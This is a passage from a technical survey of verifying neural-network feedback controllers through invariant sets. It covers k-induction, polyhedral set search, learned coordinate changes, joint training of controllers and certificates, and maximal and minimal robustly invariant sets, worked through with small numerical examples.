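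The cells can differ in width. Near the origin, the next state is far from either facet, so wider cells pass the check, and 23 cells of unequal width are enough for [−0.13, 0.13]. Using fewer cells matters more with several state variables, because 65 cells along each axis make 4,225 cells in two dimensions and about 75 billion in six.

Better bounds also help. For a ≤ 1, both neurons are stable, so bound propagation over the whole step is exact and a single pass proves even [−0.125, 0.125]. For smooth functions, the error of good affine bounds shrinks with h² instead of h, so a margin 100 times smaller needs cells only 10 times narrower. Some errors, such as that of a lookup table with fixed precision, do not shrink with the cells. If such an error exceeds the margin, cutting the set more finely will never make the check pass.

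The error only has to be small at states where the margin is small. On [−4.4, 4.4] the margin is 0.02, but splitting the interval at −1 and 1 into three cells is enough to complete the proof. The network's output is exactly −1 on the top cell, [1, 4.4], so bounding it separately adds no error.

### Telling the causes apart

Only the first of the intervals [−0.13, 0.13] and [−0.11, 0.11] is invariant, but with 7 cells the bounds for both exceed their limits by 0.03 to 0.04, so the bounds alone can't distinguish them. The quickest check is usually to look for a state that escapes, by simulation or gradient search. In [−0.11, 0.11], the state 0.11 moves to 0.122, which proves that the interval isn't invariant. The algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis instead looks for a whole cell that leaves the set.

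If the search finds no escaping state, the next step is to tighten the bounds by splitting the set into smaller cells. As the cells shrink, the bound falls towards the exact maximum, and the check eventually passes if the margin is positive and no fixed error remains. If the margin is zero, the splitting may never end, because no state escapes but any error in the bound makes the check fail. An exact method, where one applies, decides the question.

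A wrong shape is harder to recognise, because each candidate of that shape does have an escaping state. One failed candidate, such as [−0.11, 0.11], is little evidence that the shape is wrong. The shape is more suspect if simulated trajectories stay safe but every candidate tried fails, whatever its size and proportions. Trying more candidates cannot prove that none works, so the proof requires a general argument. In the cruise control task of *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, for example, octagons could not be invariant because they bounded the position of cars that never stop.

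### Why learned controllers leave little margin

Training usually rewards performance or imitation of another controller, not the margin of a set that someone will later try to certify. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, the choice of reward function did not correlate strongly with whether the controller proved safe.

One common flaw is a small offset near the target. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, point out that a trained ReLU network does not in general produce the right control input at the resting point. In their test, a network trained to imitate an optimal controller brought the state close to the target but not onto it. They corrected this with a very small adjustment to the weights and bias of the last layer.

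A small offset in the network's output can remove most of a margin. If the network in the running example computed −x + 0.05 near the origin, the undisturbed loop would settle at 0.0625 instead of 0. The margin of [−0.2, 0.2] would drop from 0.06 to 0.01, and the check would need 40 cells instead of 7. With an offset of 0.07, the interval would no longer be invariant.

Steep controllers can overshoot, which also reduces the margin. If the actuator allowed u = −2x, the loop would become x⁺ = −0.8x + w. The margin of [−1, 1] would fall from 0.7 to 0.1, and the number of cells needed would rise from 3 to 24. A short sampling period also reduces the margin, because even a well-behaved loop moves the state only slightly inward in one step.

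The check also covers states that the network rarely saw in training. On [−4.4, 4.4], an output of −0.97 instead of −1 at x = 4.4 would let the state reach 4.41. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) give evidence that networks differ in such regions. They trained several versions of a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, using the same data and reaching about the same reward. When the connection was congested, some versions failed to slow down only if the measured congestion varied by a factor of two or more. Whether others failed depended on how high the congestion measurements were. Amir and colleagues conclude that networks with equal reward in training may behave very differently elsewhere. Neither they nor Karg and Lucia measured margins, so this evidence supports the explanation only indirectly.

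### A safe loop with no invariant box

Consider a loop in the plane that rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.8 at each step:

x⁺ = 0.566(x − y), y⁺ = 0.566(x + y),

where 0.566 is 0.8/√2. Every trajectory approaches the origin, but no box is invariant. If a box has width p and height q, its image extends over 0.566(p + q) in both directions. For the image to fit, this number must be at most p and also at most q. Adding the two conditions gives 1.13(p + q) ≤ p + q, which is false unless the box is a single point. The argument doesn't depend on where the box is centred, and the calculation is exact, so better bounds would change nothing.

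A regular octagon centred at the origin is invariant because a rotation by 45 degrees maps it onto itself, and the shrinking then moves every facet a fifth of the way toward the origin. One such octagon is the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 with its corners cut off by |x + y| ≤ √2 and |x − y| ≤ √2.

The loop that Karg and Lucia verified has the same difficulty. They call their plant a double integrator, but the matrix they give rotates the plane by 1 radian per step without shrinking it. Both coordinates must stay between −5 and 5, and the input must stay between −1 and 1. From the corner (5, −5), the first coordinate moves to at least 6.45 whatever the input, so no controller can make this square invariant. Karg and Lucia instead used a mixed-integer program to show that the loop maps a ten-sided polygon into itself when the controller is a network with ten hidden neurons, after correction and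 with its output limited to the permitted range.

### Sets that return after k steps

The square S = [−1, 1]² can still give a proof for the 45-degree loop. One step turns S into a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at distance 1.13 from the origin, outside S. The next step turns the diamond into [−0.64, 0.64]², which lies inside S. The union of the square and the diamond is therefore invariant.

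More generally, a set S is *k-step invariant* if every trajectory that starts in S is back in S after exactly k steps, for every sequence of disturbances within the bound. The union of S and its exact images after 1, 2, …, k − 1 steps is then invariant in the ordinary sense. The earlier forward computation used the case where S is the initial set. For a safety proof, S must contain the initial states, and the whole union must lie in the safe set. For example, if the specification permitted only coordinates between −1.1 and 1.1, the square would lie inside the safe set and every trajectory from it would return after two steps, but the state (1, 1) would move to (0, 1.13) at the first step and violate the limit.

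Disturbances reduce the margin by which the square returns to itself. If a disturbance can shift each coordinate by up to d at every step, two steps take the square into the box with half-width 0.64 + 2.13d, so the square still returns for d up to 0.168.

Checking k steps instead of one helps only if the tool bounds the steps together with less error than it would accumulate by bounding them one at a time. If it draws a box around the set after each step, [−1, 1]² grows to [−1.13, 1.13]² and then to [−1.28, 1.28]², and the proof fails. The same applies to a loop that shrinks the state slowly, such as x⁺ = 0.99x. Computed exactly, one step leaves [−1, 1] a margin of only 0.01, while 50 steps leave 0.39. But if the tool adds an error e to each end of the interval at each step, the 50-step check passes exactly when e ≤ 0.01, the same condition as for one step.

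### k-induction

Instead of letting the state leave S for a while, *k-induction* requires it to stay in S and uses more of its history. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) traces the idea to hardware and software verification. The proof has three conditions:

- from every allowed initial state, the states x₀, x₁, …, x_{k−1} all lie in S;
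- if k consecutive states of any trajectory lie in S, the next state also lies in S;
- S lies inside the safe set.

The first two conditions must hold for every sequence of disturbances, and the trajectory in the second may begin anywhere in S, even at a point the loop can't reach. With k = 1, the three conditions are those for an ordinary invariant set.

For the 45-degree loop, let S = [−1, 1]² be the safe set itself and let the loop start in [−0.88, 0.88]². The one-step check on S fails at the corners, but the proof succeeds with k = 2. The first step takes the initial square to a diamond with corners at distance 0.996, so x₀ and x₁ both lie in S and the first condition holds. The second condition also holds, because x₂ lies in [−0.64, 0.64]² for any x₀ in S.

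This proof relies on an invariant set the tool never has to construct. The set consists of the states in S from which the next k − 1 states also lie in S under every disturbance. In this example, it is S with the corners where |x + y| or |x − y| exceeds 1.77 removed, which leaves another octagon, though not a regular one. So k-induction implies that an invariant set exists inside S, whereas k-step invariance implies that one exists that contains S.

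Raising k does not always help. In the running example, the safe set [−5, 5] fails for every k, even if the loop starts in [−1, 1]. A steady disturbance can drive a trajectory that starts above 4.5 out of the safe set, and this takes longer the closer the start is to 4.5. So for any k, some trajectory stays safe for k consecutive states and then leaves. The loop never reaches states above 4.5 from [−1, 1], but k-induction cannot exclude them unless the user chooses a smaller S.

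### k-induction on learned controllers

Amir and colleagues built k-induction into a tool called whiRL 2.0. For each k, the tool first looks for a violation within k steps of an initial state, which would refute the property. It then looks for a violating sequence of k states that may begin anywhere. If none exists, the property holds. If the tool finds one that begins at a non-initial state, the result is inconclusive because the loop may never reach that state, so the tool tries a larger k.

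Their main test was Aurora, the data-rate controller, which takes three measurements from each of the last ten decisions as input and has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons. They asked whether Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. Unlike safety, these properties require something good to happen eventually, but a similar query can prove them. It checks whether there can be k consecutive states without the desired action. If there can't, the action occurs at least once in every k steps. The proof took a few seconds for excellent conditions, with k = 2, and about 4.5 hours for poor conditions, with k = 5.

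The query contains k copies of the network, and Amir and colleagues warn that the running time can therefore grow exponentially with k. They reduce the work by using the overlap between successive inputs. Each new input drops the oldest of ten groups of measurements and adds a new one, so five copies of the Aurora network involve 42 separate measurements instead of 150. A plant with ordinary physical state variables has no such overlap, although its equations link successive states.

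Amir and colleagues also studied Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video. They proved in about 20 minutes, with k = 1, that it does not choose the highest resolution when downloads are slow and little video is buffered. In their query, k = 1 means a single state and no transition, so the result covers only the network's response, not the feedback loop.

Noise adds still more variables to the k-step check. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies k-induction to loops in which the network reads the state with a random error. Each state variable has a separate error at each step, so for a plant with six state variables and k = 5, the result of the k-step update depends on 30 error values as well as the six initial state values.

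That work uses *barrier certificates*, functions B of the state that are low at the initial states and high at the unsafe ones. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) gives the k-inductive version, with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η. It applies k-induction to the set where B ≤ δ. B must be at most γ at the first k states of every trajectory from an initial state, and at least η at every unsafe state. Whenever B is at most δ at k consecutive states, it must also be at most δ at the next.

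They also state that, for every k, such a function exists if and only if the loop is safe under all disturbances. In principle, then, a larger k doesn't increase the number of loops that can be proved safe, but it can allow a simpler function. For the 45-degree loop started in [−0.88, 0.88]², the larger of |x| and |y| works with k = 2. With k = 1, the function needs extra terms for the diagonals, such as |x + y|/1.76 and |x − y|/1.76.

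*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a condition closer to k-step invariance. Its function B must start below 0 and rise by at most ε in one step. If B ≤ 0 at some state, then k steps later B must be no higher than it was at that state. B can reach (k − 1)ε in between, so it must exceed that value at every unsafe state. For the 45-degree loop with k = 2, the function max(|x|, |y|) − 1 meets these conditions with ε = 0.132, provided every unsafe state has a coordinate with absolute value above 1.132.

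Wooding and colleagues train a neural network to serve as B and have an SMT solver look for counterexamples, which they add to the training data before trying again. They tested this on three nonlinear systems without neural controllers, so the only network is the certificate. The only model of the system they assume is a list of terms that its equations may contain, and they fit the coefficients to a single noise-free trajectory. The guarantee depends on that list being complete.

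## Searching for a polyhedral invariant set

The one-step check and the boundary check both need a candidate set. If nobody supplies one, a tool has to search for it. The search may rely on guesses, simulations or training. A poor search wastes time, but it cannot lead to an unsafe loop being certified, because the candidate must still pass a check at the end.

### Shrinking the safe set

The simplest search fixes a template and starts from the safe set, or from a polyhedron of that template inside it. Each round consists of three operations:

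1. bound the next state in every facet direction over the current set;
2. if every bound respects its facet, stop, because the set is invariant;
3. otherwise move one or more facets inwards and start the next round.

The search fails if a cut removes an allowed initial state or leaves the set empty.

A round takes little time when bound propagation supplies the bounds. For linear plants, Everett and colleagues show that once a tool has affine bounds on the network, it can bound the next state in each facet direction by solving a linear program over the current polytope. They use the optima to place the facets of the next reachable set, whereas in a search for an invariant set the tool compares them with the current polytope's facets.

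In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the safe set [−5, 5] fails because its image reaches 5.1. Multiplying both ends by 0.9 gives [−4.5, 4.5], which passes with zero margin because its image reaches exactly 4.5. A tool with any bounding error there would reject this interval and shrink it again to [−4.05, 4.05], where the margin is 0.09. With a factor of 0.95, the interval after the second shrink fails by 0.0025, and the one after the third, [−4.29, 4.29], passes. A factor of 0.02 would give [−0.1, 0.1], which is too small to remain invariant under the disturbance, so the search would skip every invariant interval.

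A more careful rule removes only the states that escape. The states that escape [−a, a] are those with 1.2x − 0.9 > a and their mirror images, so the new half-width is (a + 0.9)/1.2. Starting from 5, the half-width shrinks to 4.917, then 4.847, then 4.789. Its distance to 4.5 shrinks by a factor of 1.2 each round but never reaches zero, so every interval in the sequence fails the check. After 20 rounds the half-width is still 4.513. Exact reachable sets stalled the same way in the forward computation, and a little extra slack again solves the problem. If the tool cuts off an extra 0.05 each round, the sixth interval, [−4.468, 4.468], passes. In general, a search that moves some facet inwards by a fixed minimum amount each round must end with either an invariant set or an empty one.

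With more than one state variable, the tool also has to decide which facet to move. Consider a loop whose network acts linearly near the origin, so that

x⁺ = 0.5x + y, y⁺ = −0.4x + 0.3y.

Every trajectory spirals into the origin. The search starts from a box with half-width 1 in both directions:

| Half-width in x | Half-width in y | Largest next x | Largest next y | Facets that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
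| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | x |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.66 | x |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | y |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 0.5 | x |

The second row moves the facet that the loop crossed, but the excess grows from 0.5 to 0.55 because most of it comes from y. The third row cuts y instead, and the x facets now pass. But the y facets, which passed before, now fail because their limit dropped from 1 to 0.5, while the largest next y dropped only from 0.7 to 0.55. A tool therefore has to recheck every facet after every cut.

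If the search continues from the fourth row, each pair of cuts scales the box by 0.875, so it shrinks towards the origin. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, the box is empty after the second pair of cuts. This shrinking is correct because no box of positive size centred on the origin is invariant. The x facets require the half-width in y to be at most half the half-width in x, while the y facets require it to be at least four sevenths of the half-width in x. An empty result is weaker evidence that no invariant box exists when the bounds are loose or the cuts are larger than necessary, as with the factor of 0.02.

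A set made of many small boxes can be cut more finely than a single polyhedron. Ye and colleagues use such sets for plants whose input can be chosen freely, so for each box they must find the inputs that take every state in the box back into the set. Because their bounds on the next state are affine in the input, the inputs at which a bound crosses a grid line divide the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, the bounding box of the next state meets the same grid cells, so one test per region is enough.

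A search can also start from a small invariant set, called a seed, and grow it. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) converts a system described by a ReLU network into an explicit list of affine pieces. Once a seed has been found, it repeatedly adds the states that can enter the set in one step, until the set stops growing or the computing resources run out. In the running example, the seed [−1, 1] grows to [−1.58, 1.58] and then to [−2.07, 2.07]. Every intermediate set is invariant, so the user can stop at any time, whereas a shrinking search produces an invariant set only in its last round.

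### Choosing the facet directions

No choice of half-widths could make the box invariant in the spiralling loop, because the box needed another pair of facets. The next value of x is 0.5x + y, so the condition |0.5x + y| ≤ 1 keeps the next x within its limit. Adding this condition to the original square gives a hexagon. On the hexagon, the largest next x is 1 and the largest next y is 0.7. The next value of 0.5x + y is −0.15x + 0.8y, which is at most 0.95. All the facets pass, but the x facets have zero margin. A smaller set can be easier to certify. Tightening the other conditions to |y| ≤ 0.8 and |0.5x + y| ≤ 0.9 gives every facet a margin of at least 0.1.

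The same idea works for other loops near their resting point. If the linearised loop there is x⁺ = Ax, the next value in a facet direction H_i is (H_i A)x, so H_i A is a natural direction to add. The new facet must also be checked, which may give another direction to add. If the linearised loop is stable, these products shrink, and eventually the existing facets imply the next condition.

Farther from the resting point, the search can take facet directions from states that escape the candidate set. With a linear plant and a ReLU network, the loop is affine around almost every state. Near an escaping state, the largest next value in the direction of the violated facet is therefore c·x + d, where d includes the worst disturbance. Within that affine region, the cut c·x + d ≤ h_i removes exactly the states that escape through this facet. In the spiralling loop, the corner (1, 1) escapes and gives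 the cut 0.5x + y ≤ 1. The same cut may also remove states in other affine regions that did not need to be removed.

Changing coordinates can remove the need for extra facets. Harapanahalli and colleagues use parallelotopes, which are boxes in the coordinates given by the Jordan decomposition. For the spiralling loop, the decomposition does not separate the two coordinates, because they rotate into each other. Even in the new coordinates, one step can move a point of a square out to 1.02 times the square's half-width, so the square narrowly fails to be invariant.

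Simulated trajectories show roughly where a loop goes, but a candidate set based on them can be too large. This would happen in the running example if the simulations left out the disturbance, because every start below 5 would then return towards the origin. A start at 4.9, for instance, moves to 4.88 and then further down. *Control Lyapunov Function Design via Configuration-Constrained Polyhedral Computing* (2025) instead takes facet directions from points sampled on a control-invariant set computed beforehand. It also tries random directions for comparison, and recommends a finer template where the error is too large.

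Facet directions can also come from the network's weights. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) notes that a fixed template makes unions and intersections efficient, but that a template that fits the reachable sets is hard to choose in advance, so its method computes new directions at every layer. If a layer multiplies x by an invertible matrix W, a facet with direction c becomes a facet with direction cW⁻¹. For other matrices, the method uses a pseudoinverse. This suits reachable sets, whose shape may change at every step. An invariant set needs the same facets before and after the step, so directions computed this way are only candidates.

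Once the directions are fixed, an optimiser could search over all the offsets directly for values that make the polytope invariant. *On Universal Minkowski Classes of Polytopes* (2026) explains why this is difficult even for a linear plant. The invariance conditions apply at the polytope's corners, and how the corners depend on the offsets changes as facets appear and disappear. The feasible offsets therefore generally form a non-convex set. For example, the polygon defined by |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 and |0.5x + y| ≤ r has six corners when r is between 0.5 and 1.5, but only four when r is above 1.5, because the last condition then has no effect.

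The difficulty disappears if the designer fixes which facets meet at each corner. The corner where x = p meets 0.5x + y = r is then always (p, r − 0.5p), which is linear in the offsets. But the search can no longer find polytopes with a different arrangement of corners. Neural feedback loops pose a further problem because the network is nonlinear over the set, so the worst state may not be at a corner.

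### A learned change of coordinates

Song and colleagues fix the candidate set as a hypercube and train the coordinates in which it is defined, leaving the controller unchanged. They do this because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, and they consider it unlikely that a strongly nonlinear loop has an invariant box in its original coordinates.

An *invertible network* T computes the coordinates, mapping each state x to a point z = T(x) from which x can be recovered exactly. A common design leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute how far to shift and stretch the others, so the same unchanged coordinates can be used to undo the operation. For example, the map z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ − x₁² is invertible, and the square |z₁| ≤ 1, |z₂| ≤ 1 corresponds to a band in the original coordinates that bends along a parabola.

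In the new coordinates, one step of the loop is

z⁺ = T(f(T⁻¹(z))),

where f is one step of the plant and controller together. If this map sends the hypercube into itself, the corresponding set in the original coordinates is invariant too. Suppose x is in that set. Then T(x) is in the hypercube, so T(f(x)) is as well, and f(x) is back in the set.

Training adjusts T so that trajectories from the hypercube |z_i| ≤ 1 stay in it. For each training point, the method simulates three steps and penalises the trajectory's greatest distance outside a slightly smaller cube, with half-width 0.995. Each round uses random points inside the cube, random points on its boundary, points that a gradient search has moved towards the worst violation, and boundary points that produced violations in earlier rounds. This last group has the greatest weight, and the worst quarter of each group gets extra weight.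 A further penalty keeps the centre of the set near a point that domain experts prefer.

Passing these simulations does not prove that the set is invariant, so α,β-CROWN then bounds the whole map z⁺ over the cube. The computation graph contains the inverse network, the controller, the plant and the forward network. If the verifier proves that z⁺ maps the cube into itself, the set is invariant. Otherwise the procedure reports failure.

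Because T and its inverse are continuous, the certified set can be curved but cannot have a hole, so it cannot surround an obstacle, unlike the polytopes with polytopic holes that Jouret and colleagues check. The model also has no disturbance, so the sets are invariant but not robustly invariant. Between sampling instants, the state may leave the set by a bounded distance, so a safety proof must enlarge the set by that distance before comparing it with the forbidden states.

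### The 45 test systems

The tests cover an inverted pendulum, a cart-pole and PVTOL (a model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft moving in a vertical plane). Song and colleagues trained the controllers with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The *preferred size* is the volume of a box that domain experts specified, and the sizes of the certified sets are estimates from random sampling.

| System | State variables | Neurons in controller | Proved invariant | Smallest set | Median set | Largest set | Preferred size |
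|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 0.929 | 1.307 | 1.308 | 1.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 0.033 | 0.346 | 1.348 | 0.896 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 24 | 5 of 5 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 51.2 |

A proof for all 45 systems is a strong result, but they amount to fewer than 45 independent tests. For the pendulum, the published minimum, median, mean and maximum are all consistent with 19 of the 20 sets having nearly the same size, widths and centre and one being different, so the pendulum tests amount to little more than two cases. The cart-pole sets vary much more, with the largest about 40 times the size of the smallest.

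The PVTOL sets have only about 0.02 per cent of the preferred volume, although they are not small in every direction. Their median width is 2.07 in the first coordinate, where the experts preferred 2, and ranges from 18 to 119 per cent of the preferred width in the others. A box with the six median widths has a volume of about 4.2, of which the median set fills 0.3 per cent, whereas a six-dimensional ball fills 8 per cent of the box around it. The median set fills about 3 per cent of the corresponding box for cart-pole and half for the pendulum. The certified PVTOL sets must therefore be thin, slanted or curved. If the specification allows each state variable to start anywhere in its own range, the starting states form a box, and only a small box fits inside such a set.

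Song and colleagues compare their method with one that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, which trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Song's group used a configuration setting to keep the controller fixed, and the altered method found no invariant set for any of the 45 systems. It took clearly longer than the method from Song's group on the pendulum and cart-pole systems. It took less time on PVTOL, partly because it stopped searching quickly there.

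This comparison is weak evidence of how hard the 45 systems are. Song and colleagues acknowledge that Yang and colleagues designed their method to adjust the controller. A Lyapunov function is also a stricter requirement than an invariant set. If a system settles slightly off target under its trained controller, no function that is lowest at the target can decrease along every trajectory, which may explain some of the failures.

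A more informative baseline would be a linear change of coordinates with the same final check, which would show whether the loops need an invertible network. Song and colleagues exclude the parallelotope method of Harapanahalli and colleagues because it checks a candidate set but offers no way to find another if the check fails. They know of no earlier work that addresses exactly their problem.

### Training the controller together with the set

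A designer who can still change the controller has more freedom. Harapanahalli and Coogan fix a polytope and train the network until the polytope is invariant. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

Σ ReLU(outward speed bound + ε),

with one term per facet. The outward speed bound comes from the embedding system, and ε is a small positive number. The penalty is zero once every facet passes with a margin of ε, and training then improves only the usual objective until some facet falls short again. Every evaluation of the bounds is also a complete invariance test, so a network that passes needs no separate verification.

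The polytope has more pairs of facets than the plant has state variables, so the bounding method can recover the state from the facet values in more than one way. If the facets limit x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, a tool can recover x₁ directly or by subtracting x₂ from x₁ + x₂. Both are correct for any actual state, but they give different interval bounds. Harapanahalli and Coogan train this choice along with the network and report that it is crucial in practice.

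For their segway model, they took the polytope's facet directions from a conventional linear controller. They then trained the network to imitate that controller while making the polytope invariant, even with 2 per cent uncertainty in each of eleven parameters. Compilation took 139 seconds and training 11.4 seconds. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained the network first and verified it afterwards, which took 2,758 seconds but gave the much larger set mentioned earlier.

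The larger test is a platoon of vehicles with two state variables each. Every vehicle runs the same network, and a disturbance changes its acceleration by up to 10 per cent.

| Vehicles | State variables | Compilation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 35.8 s | 6.9 s |
| 10 | 20 | 64.4 s | 57.7 s |
| 16 | 32 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

No other method in this section reaches 56 state variables, but the platoon's structure makes the problem easier because the network takes only six inputs for each vehicle and the polytope limits each vehicle separately. The training objective was also invariance alone, so the test does not measure how much the guarantee reduces performance.

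*ShardNet* (2026) trains a controller to keep the state in a given union of polyhedra, provided that the union is control-invariant. The method describes the pairs of state and input that lead back into the set, and fixing the current state then gives the permitted inputs. In the running example with |u| ≤ 1 and the set [−4.5, 4.5], the controller may use any input at state 2 but only u = −1 at state 4.5.

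A related approach trains for *contraction*, meaning that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a controller together with a *metric*, a way of measuring distance that varies over the state space. Bound propagation computes upper and lower limits for each entry of the n × n matrix that determines whether distances shrink. Checking every combination of these limits would take 2^(n²) tests, more than 10³⁰ for n = 10. The paper uses a theorem that reduces this to 2^n, or 1,024. For a quadrotor model with ten state variables, training took less than ten minutes after compilation.

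A contraction region need not be invariant, because contraction guarantees that two trajectories approach each other only while both stay in the region. An example is the continuous version of the running example without disturbance, ẋ = 0.2x − clip(x, −1, 1). On [0.5, 1], distances between trajectories shrink, but every trajectory leaves the interval on its way to the origin. On [−4, 4], the state never leaves, but the ordinary distance between two trajectories grows while both are above 1. A metric that gives more weight to distances near the ends can make [−4, 4] contracting as well, which is one reason to train the metric, but invariance still has to be proved separately.

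A regulator who must judge a finished controller cannot use any of these training methods. Fixing the controller limits which sets can be invariant. In the running example, a designer can make [−0.1, 0.1] invariant by retraining the network to output −1.2x near the origin, but with the network as given, no interval that small is invariant. The correction by Karg and Lucia changes only the last layer, but it still produces a different controller from the one the vendor delivered.

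### Candidates from a language model

The final check doesn't depend on how a candidate was found, so even a language model can propose one. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose Lyapunov functions or barrier certificates, and a control rule where the system needs one. The candidates are formulas, so the sets they describe are usually curved. One example is the barrier certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative at every unsafe state.

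A quick test on sampled states discards candidates with obvious violations. SMT solvers then spend up to 30 seconds on each condition of the proof, and the conditions they cannot settle go to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. A second agent writes the Lean proofs and revises them when Lean reports errors. For the unit circle, the solvers proved three conditions, but the fourth contained a cosine and exceeded the time limit. The agent proved it in Lean on the third attempt. When a candidate fails, the language model receives the counterexample or the unfinished proof and proposes another candidate, up to five in all.

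Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 systems and verified 81, of which 63 needed no feedback. The method verified 57 systems with only the SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. At least one of five earlier tools supports 51 of the 105 systems. The new method verified 40 of those 51. The earlier tools verified 19 under their own conditions, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions.

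The control rules are also short formulas, so these results do not show how well the method would work on a trained neural controller, whose formula has a term for every neuron. A language model could still suggest facet directions or coordinates for a neural feedback loop, and a neural network verifier could do the one-step check.

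## The largest and the smallest invariant set of a loop

A loop usually has many invariant sets. In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and safe set [−5, 5], a search may return any interval that contains [−0.125, 0.125] and lies within [−4.5, 4.5]. The largest invariant set inside the safe set contains exactly the states where the loop may start. The smallest one around a steady state is where the loop settles.

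Any union of robustly invariant sets is robustly invariant, because a state in the union lies in one of the sets and its next state stays in that set. The safe set therefore always has a largest robustly invariant subset, the union of all such subsets, called the *maximal robustly invariant set*. From any state outside it, some sequence of disturbances eventually drives the loop out of the safe set.

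Intersections of robustly invariant sets are also robustly invariant, but they may be empty. In the example, [5.5, ∞) is robustly invariant, since even the lowest disturbance, w = −0.1, leaves 5.5 unchanged, but it shares no state with [−0.125, 0.125]. The smallest set is therefore defined around a steady state of the undisturbed loop. The *minimal robustly invariant set* around that state is the intersection of all closed robustly invariant sets that contain it. In the example, the minimal set around 0 is [−0.125, 0.125]. Every trajectory that starts strictly between −4.5 and 4.5 approaches this interval, although a steady disturbance of 0.1 can keep it slightly above 0.125 forever. No smaller closed interval containing 0 is robustly invariant, because a steady disturbance c drives the state towards c/0.8, which can be any point of [−0.125, 0.125].

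The largest and smallest invariant sets approach each other as the disturbance grows. With |w| ≤ d, the invariant intervals have half-widths between d/0.8 and 5(1 − d). At d = 0.8 both limits equal 1, and for larger d no invariant interval exists. Schulze Darup, Schaich and Cannon (2016) show that for linear loops this transition happens at a unique scale of the disturbance, and give an efficient algorithm for computing it.

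### Closing in on the largest set

The standard computation repeatedly removes the states that can escape:

Ω₀ = the safe set, and Ω_{k+1} = {x in Ω_k : every successor of x lies in Ω_k}.

Ω_k contains exactly the states from which the loop stays safe for k steps under every disturbance. If Ω_{k+1} = Ω_k, the computation has found the maximal set and can stop. In the example, this computation is the careful version of the shrinking search from the previous section. The interval's half-width after k rounds is 4.5 + 0.5/1.2^k. None of these intervals is invariant, but we can use them to identify unsafe starts. For example, 4.85 lies outside Ω₂, and a disturbance of 0.1 moves the state from there to 4.92 and then to 5.004.

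The growing search applies the same backward step to a small invariant set, so its intervals lie inside the maximal set. If the search starts from [−1, 1], the interval's half-width after k rounds is 4.5 − 3.5/1.2^k.

| Round | Half-width when shrinking from [−5, 5] | Half-width when growing from [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.917 | 1.583 |
| 2 | 4.847 | 2.069 |
| 10 | 4.581 | 3.935 |
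| 20 | 4.513 | 4.409 |

After 20 rounds, the edge of the largest set therefore lies between 4.409 and 4.513. *Computation and bounding of robust invariant sets for uncertain systems*, by Benlaoukli, Olaru and Boucher, also computes upper and lower bounds on the largest set, for linear systems with uncertain parameters. The two bounds may never meet, because growing the small initial set adds only states that eventually enter it. A loop with a second resting point needs a second starting set.

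### When the shrinking stops

The shrinking stops after N rounds if every state from which the loop is safe for N steps is safe for all time. In the running example, no N satisfies this condition, for the same reason that k-induction fails on [−5, 5] for every k. If the specification permitted only |x| ≤ 3, the computation would stop immediately, since [−3, 3] is invariant.

Stable linear loops are easier. For the loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and multiplies distances by 0.8, the first round reduces the safe square [−1, 1]² to the octagon from the k-induction proof, and the second round changes nothing. More generally, after t steps from x, a loop x⁺ = Ax + w reaches Aᵗx plus the accumulated disturbances. If the minimal set lies strictly inside a bounded safe set, the accumulated disturbances alone always stay at least some fixed distance from the safe set's boundary. After enough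 steps, Aᵗx is smaller than this distance for every start in the safe set, so requiring safety at later steps removes no more states.

In *Complexity bounds for the maximal admissible set of LTI systems with disturbances*, Ossareh and Kolmanovsky treat a harder version in which the loop also receives a constant command, such as a target speed. The command's effect does not fade with time, so if it brings the loop to rest at the edge of the safe set, describing the invariant set may take infinitely many conditions. The usual remedy is to tighten the limit on the resting value by a factor of 1 − ε, with ε small, which gives a slightly smaller invariant set described by finitely many conditions.

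The number of rounds is still unknown in advance, and testing whether new conditions are redundant takes many linear programs. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky therefore bound that number from the matrix A. They look for a power of A that equals a combination of lower powers with small enough coefficients, so that limits on early outputs imply the limits on later ones. For the rotating loop, A⁴ = −0.41·I, where I is the identity matrix. Without disturbance, coordinates that are within their limits now will be within them four steps later, so conditions beyond step 3 are redundant, although in fact those beyond step 1 already are. They also tried a bound based on Lyapunov functions, but on randomly chosen systems it sometimes did not exist, and when it did, it was looser than the bound from powers of A.

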